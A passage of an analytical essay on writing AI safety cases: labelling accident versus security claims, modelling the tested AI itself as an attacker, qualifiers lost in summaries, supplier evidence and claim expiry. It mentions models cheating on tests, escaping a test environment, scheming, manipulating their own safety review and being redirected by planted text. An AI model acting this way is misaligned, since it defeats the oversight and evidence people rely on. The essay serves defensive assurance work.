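A word like "low" is hard to use in a safety case without a figure or a description of what each level allows, because a reader can't tell whether it means one serious incident in ten years or in a thousand years. A developer could give the number of runs, the number in which a model acted outside its permitted scope, and the result that would raise the rating again. SC Media also reports that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model more capable than Mythos 5, which would be a reason to review the rating even without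 any incidents.

### Two labels or three

Some people would prefer a separate label for misalignment, and Shah and colleagues already distinguish it from both misuse and mistakes. The model does differ from other attackers. Its developer can retrain it, read its reasoning and rerun it from the moment it went wrong, as Anthropic did, which nobody can do with a human attacker. The remedies differ too. Removing an impossible task won't deter a thief, but it can take away the model's reason to cheat.

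The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious. A third category would help companies use that log to find causes. "Misconfiguration", "misaligned model" and "outside attacker" call for different repairs, and one incident can have more than one of these causes.

A label shows readers whether a claim holds against an attacker, regardless of whether the attacker is a criminal, a bored customer or a model optimizing for a better score. A third label, for models that act against their own safeguards, could do harm if writers came to accept weaker evidence under it because they assumed the model had no harmful intent. It would also be hard to apply to a model that an outsider has hijacked.

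Two labels are therefore enough, provided that the threat model names the AI system as an attacker wherever it could be one. An entry for a hacking test might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: agents in this test are unlikely to reach any system outside the test environment. Label: both.
  - Accident part: a wrong setting doesn't open a connection. An engineer checks this from inside the environment before every run.
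  - Security part: the attacker is the model under test, with its usual safeguards off.
    - Aim: a passing score by any means, including finding out how the test is marked.
    - Access: every service that the agents can reach, and anything that other agents have left there.
    - Knowledge: published papers about the test, and whatever the model learned about the environment in training.
    - Resources: 20,000 agents for five days, sharing what they find.
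    - Excluded: an outsider who takes control of the model, whom a separate claim covers.
  - Evidence: a red team and an equally capable model have each spent five days trying to get out. Their reports list every weakness they found and what the engineers changed.
  - Lapses: when a more capable model takes the test, or when agents communicate in a way that nobody planned.

By the last of these conditions, OpenAI's claim that the environment was isolated would have lapsed in May, about two months before the break-in.

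## Wording, reviewing and renewing the claims

Labels that separate accident-safety claims from security claims help only people who read the full safety case. Buyers, insurers and journalists usually rely on summaries written by others, and each time someone condenses the case, they can drop the words "when nobody is trying to cause harm".

### How a claim loses its qualifier

Suppose the office agent's maker runs 6,000 test payments with genuine invoices, and the agent never pays the wrong account. The maker can then say with 95% confidence that such errors affect at most one payment in 2,000. The table follows this claim through six invented documents.

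| Document | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety case | "When nobody is trying to deceive it, the agent pays the wrong account at most once in 2,000 payments. We did not assess fraud." | Nothing |
| Summary | "The agent pays the wrong account at most once in 2,000 payments." | The condition, and the gap |
| Certificate | "The payment function meets the standard." | The figure. An annex gives the scope. |
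| Sales page | "Certified safe payments" | The name of the standard, which a buyer could have looked up |
| Buyer's checklist | "Protected against payment fraud? Yes, certified." | Any sign that the claim was about accidents |
| News report | "The AI assistant that fraudsters can't fool" | Any sign of doubt |

The condition can be lost without anyone in this chain being dishonest. The summary's writer may cut it because everyone on the project already knows it. The buyer then does the most damage by asking about fraud on a form that allows only a yes or no answer. A better question would be "Which fraudster did you test against, and for how long?", because a certificate number doesn't answer it.

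Research on breaking codes offers a real example. RSA is a widely used encryption method that stays secure only while nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that made it. Chinese researchers published a paper whose title announced the first successful factorization of an RSA-2048 integer by a quantum computer. According to *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?*, they had chosen a number that was extremely easy to factor, because its two primes were almost identical. In one case the larger prime was simply the smaller one plus 6. Anyone can factor such a number N by hand, since

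N = q(q + 6) = (q + 3)² − 9.

If N is 391, adding 9 gives 400, whose square root is 20, so the primes are 20 − 3 = 17 and 20 + 3 = 23. The paper's text, but not its title, stated that it was about "a class of special integers".

A headline can also omit the qualifier. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* is about HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The AI model broke a weakened version of HAWK, but that qualifier first appears in the line below the headline, so people who read only headlines will miss it.

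Both examples exaggerate an attack rather than a safeguard, and in neither did a seller pass off a safety certificate as proof of security. Fiat Chrysler's statement after the Jeep hack came closer, because it made a claim about accidents to people worried about an attack. Even a genuine security certificate, such as the Level 1 certificate for the later Triconex controllers, can mislead a buyer.

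### Sentence patterns

The best protection for a qualifier is to build it into the sentence so that nobody can remove it without rewriting the rest. These patterns do that:

- Accident claim: "[The system] accidentally [causes this harm] at most [this often] in [this setting], based on [this evidence]. We did not assess attacks."
- Security claim: "[An attacker with these people, this time, this money and this access] has at most [this chance] of [causing this harm] in [this period], based on [who tried, and for how long]. The claim lapses on [date], or earlier if [event]."
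- Gap: "We did not assess [this attack], so this case gives no reason to think that [the system] would withstand it. [Name] will decide by [date] whether to assess it."
- Unsuccessful search: "[These testers] spent [this many hours] trying to [cause this harm] and did not succeed."

The security pattern makes the attacker the subject of the sentence, so deleting the attacker leaves the sentence ungrammatical. The accident pattern states its condition in one word, as in "The agent accidentally pays the wrong account at most once in 2,000 payments". The word "accidentally" adds little length, and a salesperson can copy the sentence without misleading anyone.

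"We did not assess attacks" is better than "attacks were not assessed" because it shows readers whom to ask and leaves open whether someone else has assessed them. A search that found no attacks that work needs its own standard wording, because it measures the effort spent searching rather than an attacker's chance of success.

### One summary, before and after

The office agent's maker might summarise its safety case like this:

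> The agent is safe to use for supplier payments. Extensive testing shows that it pays the wrong account less than once in 2,000 payments. Employees confirm all larger payments, and the agent is highly resistant to malicious content.

A reader would reasonably conclude that malicious content can't redirect a payment. But the maker's tests with planted text were about leaking files, and nobody tried to redirect any money. A corrected summary might read:

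> The agent accidentally pays the wrong account at most once in 2,000 payments, based on 6,000 tests with genuine invoices. We did not assess whether a fraudster could redirect a payment. An employee must confirm any payment above £200, but a fraudster could ask for several payments of £199. Two skilled outsiders with a month and £10,000 have at most a one-in-twenty chance of using planted text to make the agent send out a company file. These claims lapse on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model.

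The new version is more than twice as long and will probably reduce sales of the agent. But the buyer can act on it, for example by setting a daily limit on payments to any one supplier.

### A reviewer's checklist

Each question in the table catches a particular defect.

| Question | Defect it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence with the figure also show whether the claim covers attackers? | A qualifier that the next writer will drop |
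| What attack would prove the claim false? | An attacker too vague to test against |
| Who is the likeliest attacker, and does the claim cover that person? | An exclusion that removes the main danger |
| What did chance decide in the tests, and could an attacker decide it instead? | A hidden benign assumption |
| Did the testers have at least the attacker's time, money and access? | Tests by people weaker than the attacker |
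| How many attempts does the attacker get? | A rate per attempt that readers take for the whole risk |
| What do the separate safeguards share? | Layers that one attack can defeat together |
| What does each emergency procedure connect or unlock? | A safety response that lets an attacker in |
| Does each certificate or supplier's claim cover this use? | Evidence from outside its scope |
| Could the system, or its supplier, have altered the evidence? | Records that the attacker controls |
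| What has changed since the tests? | A claim that has expired |

A reviewer with little time should start with the summary, because most decisions are based on it, and check each sentence against the full case. If a sentence is stronger than the full case supports, the reviewer should return it to the writer.

The question about altered evidence matters most when the system is an AI agent that works inside the company. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that such an agent could influence the review, for example by making the case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow or creating pressure to accept it. An unreliable agent could also corrupt the evidence by accident.

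### Building on somebody else's model

The office agent's maker probably didn't train the model inside it. The maker can test its own product, but it depends on the model's developer for much of the evidence about how the model fails and how people attack it. In other industries, suppliers provide this evidence with the part. For instance, a component that complies with IEC 61508 comes with a safety manual, and railway suppliers list the conditions under which their safety claims hold.

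In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues reported that frontier AI developers don't provide a safety case for the model as a component. They had spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work beside people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its product software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it. The team tried to use that case as RobotCorp's evidence about the model.

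The case didn't transfer to RobotCorp because it covered use inside Google and assumed that Google's staff and systems were overseeing the model. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The case also defined "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, so a $500 million loss would have been consistent with the developer's claim but fifty times RobotCorp's limit. The case's writers and reviewers had also identified weaknesses that they hadn't resolved.

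The name of a safety case can also leave out a qualifier. Google DeepMind called its argument an inability case, which suggests that the model lacks a dangerous ability wherever it runs. Barrett and colleagues argue that it was a control case, which relies on safeguards around the model. A customer who read only the name would expect the claim to hold anywhere.

Google DeepMind hadn't written the case for customers, so the team's experience shows what is missing from the market more than a fault in the document. The exercise also involved only one imaginary company and one published case. The result was still discouraging, because RobotCorp's team had to add its own controls and narrow the decision from using the agent to paying for more controls and evidence. When the team compared its own safety case with official British guidance on insiders, it found it had overlooked the possibility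 that an agent could help a malicious employee or give an outsider access.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply the conditions under which each claim holds, the ways the model can fail or come under attack, and test results that customers can use to judge how capable an attacker the model itself could be. The results should be tied to an identified configuration. For the office agent, the maker might ask the developer for:

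- how often the model misreads an amount or an account number on genuine invoices;
- how often planted text gets past it, how many hours the testers spent, and which filters were on;
- what the maker has to do for those figures to hold, such as keeping the filters on;
- notice before the developer changes the model or its filters.

Notice matters because a developer can shift what a model refuses without announcing it, as SecureBio's tracking suggests.

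Developers may be unable to make a full component safety case for the most capable models. Barrett and colleagues expect developers will soon be unable to argue that such models lack dangerous abilities, and they know of no case showing that a model is safe everywhere because it has the right aims. Developers could still publish the conditions and test results. They may prefer to share details of attacks only with customers, under a confidentiality agreement, and a customer's safety case can cite those details without printing them.

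### How claims go out of date

An accident claim about a machine goes out of date as the machine is used. The motor of a spare infusion pump hardly wears while the pump sits in a hospital cupboard.

The spare pump's security claims still become less reliable over time. Suppose the pump accepts only software updates signed with a 1024-bit RSA key. The key doesn't wear out, but attackers get better at factoring.

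Researchers track progress in factoring with a public set of challenge numbers. SciTechDaily reports that the record reached 829 bits in February 2020, when keys in use were already supposed to have at least 2,048. Nadia Heninger, who was on the team that set that record, explained that regular records are necessary for updating advice on key sizes. The next record came on 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number, as Cook (2026) reports in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor *RSA-896* (2026), an 896-bit number. This raised the record by 34 bits, slightly more than the 33 it had gained over the previous six and a half years.

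Neither result needed new mathematics. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says the work used idle processors. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

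The pump's claim is clearly weaker than it was in August, even though the pump hasn't changed and nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit key. The claim would be much stronger for a pump with a 2048-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that such a key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. Even so, the American standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA from 2030 and disallow it from 2035.

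RSA is an unusually easy case because anyone can look up the factoring record and compare it with the length of a key. The record includes only published results, though, so a secretive state may be further ahead. Most safeguards have no such public measure, so their owners have to rely on reports about attackers in general.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one such report on 24 November 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It called its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* because none of the weaknesses was new. The attackers' tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from their failures and cost little to run. NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

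This changes a threat model's entries for time, money and number of attempts more than its list of attacks. A claim that relied on a sound lock may survive with little change, but one that relied on nobody bothering to look for a forgotten password probably won't. NCSC also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier. A claim that depends on an alarm should therefore have an early renewal date.

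The cyber threat changed quickly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. On 1 December, a week after its report on the rise in attacks, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw. A safety case that its owner reviews every January would have missed all of this for months.

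The office agent's threat model lets the outsider use "any AI model on the market". This wording was a good choice because the attacker in the claim keeps up with real attackers. But the claim also gets stricter every time a better model goes on sale, while the evidence still comes from tests with older models.

### When to reopen a claim

The writer should choose the events that bring a renewal date forward in advance, when no deadline or sale depends on the answer.

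| Event | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| A part reaches its rated life, or fails more often than the case allows | Accident claims about that part |
| Somebody uses the system in a new setting or connects it to a new network | Accident and security claims |
| The developer changes the model, its tools or its filters | Accident and security claims |
| The maker installs a security patch | Accident claims about the software it changes, and the security claim it is meant to repair |
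| Somebody publishes an attack on a similar system, or a public record passes a set mark | Security claims that rely on the same defence |
| A new AI model does clearly better at attacks than those the testers used | Security claims whose attacker could use it |
| A supplier closes or stops issuing patches | Security claims that rely on its repairs |
| An alarm or near miss that nobody can explain | Accident and security claims, until somebody finds the cause |

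A patch may make a security claim true again while changing software that engineers had tested for accident safety. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin, so a maker that repeated every accident test after every patch might never finish. The maker needs a short set of tests to run after each patch and a rule for which patches require the full set.

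A trigger also has to leave time to act. If the pump's maker had decided in 2020 to reopen its claim when the factoring record passed 850 bits, it would have had to do so on 3 September 2026, and replacing the key in every pump could take a year. The maker should therefore base the threshold on how long the replacement takes, and allow for the record jumping twice in a month.

RobotCorp's imaginary safety case has a stricter rule. Its main claim is valid for three months, and if the model changes, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent can't add code to the company's products until the team has validated the claim again. The permission stops by default, so nobody has to notice the change and argue for a halt. Barrett and colleagues still list problems with timing, including growth in the agent's abilities within the three months and code already in shipped robots. Withdrawing the agent's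 permission doesn't affect that code, so the code needs its own claim.

### Unread caveats and false comfort

A sceptic could object that this care makes the problem worse, because busy people skip long caveats and a thick document with dates and signatures looks reassuring even if its argument is poor. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for AI, but acknowledge that critics have already said such cases can give false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. AI adds to the worry because a company can now use it to generate a coherent-looking case that nobody on its staff understands.

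The sceptic is right that a page of exclusions at the back of a safety case protects the writer more than the reader, which is why the sentence patterns put the condition inside the claim. A summary should also contain few claims. If a buyer will read only five sentences, one of them has to state the gap that matters most to that buyer.

Barrett and colleagues propose testing the person who approves the system as well as the document. That person would explain part of the case in plain words, defend it without help from an AI, and find the flaw in a plausible argument. They would also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. This would catch an executive who signs without reading, but the team has designed the tests without yet trying to take them. A chief executive will also have to rely on specialists for some of the answers, and it isn't clear how much they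 can rely on them and still pass.

Renewal rules can protect even buyers who don't read the caveats. If an agent loses its permission to make payments on the day its claim expires, the buyer can't keep relying on the expired claim. This works only for claims tied to a permission that can be switched off, and someone under pressure can still extend the expiry date, so the record should show who extended it and on what new evidence.

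Buyers may still be falsely reassured, mostly when makers don't mention what they left unassessed. A maker that writes "We did not assess fraud" may lose a sale to a competitor that didn't assess it either but doesn't say so. Buyers can remove that advantage by treating every claim that doesn't mention attackers as covering only accidents, and by asking both makers the same question about fraud.
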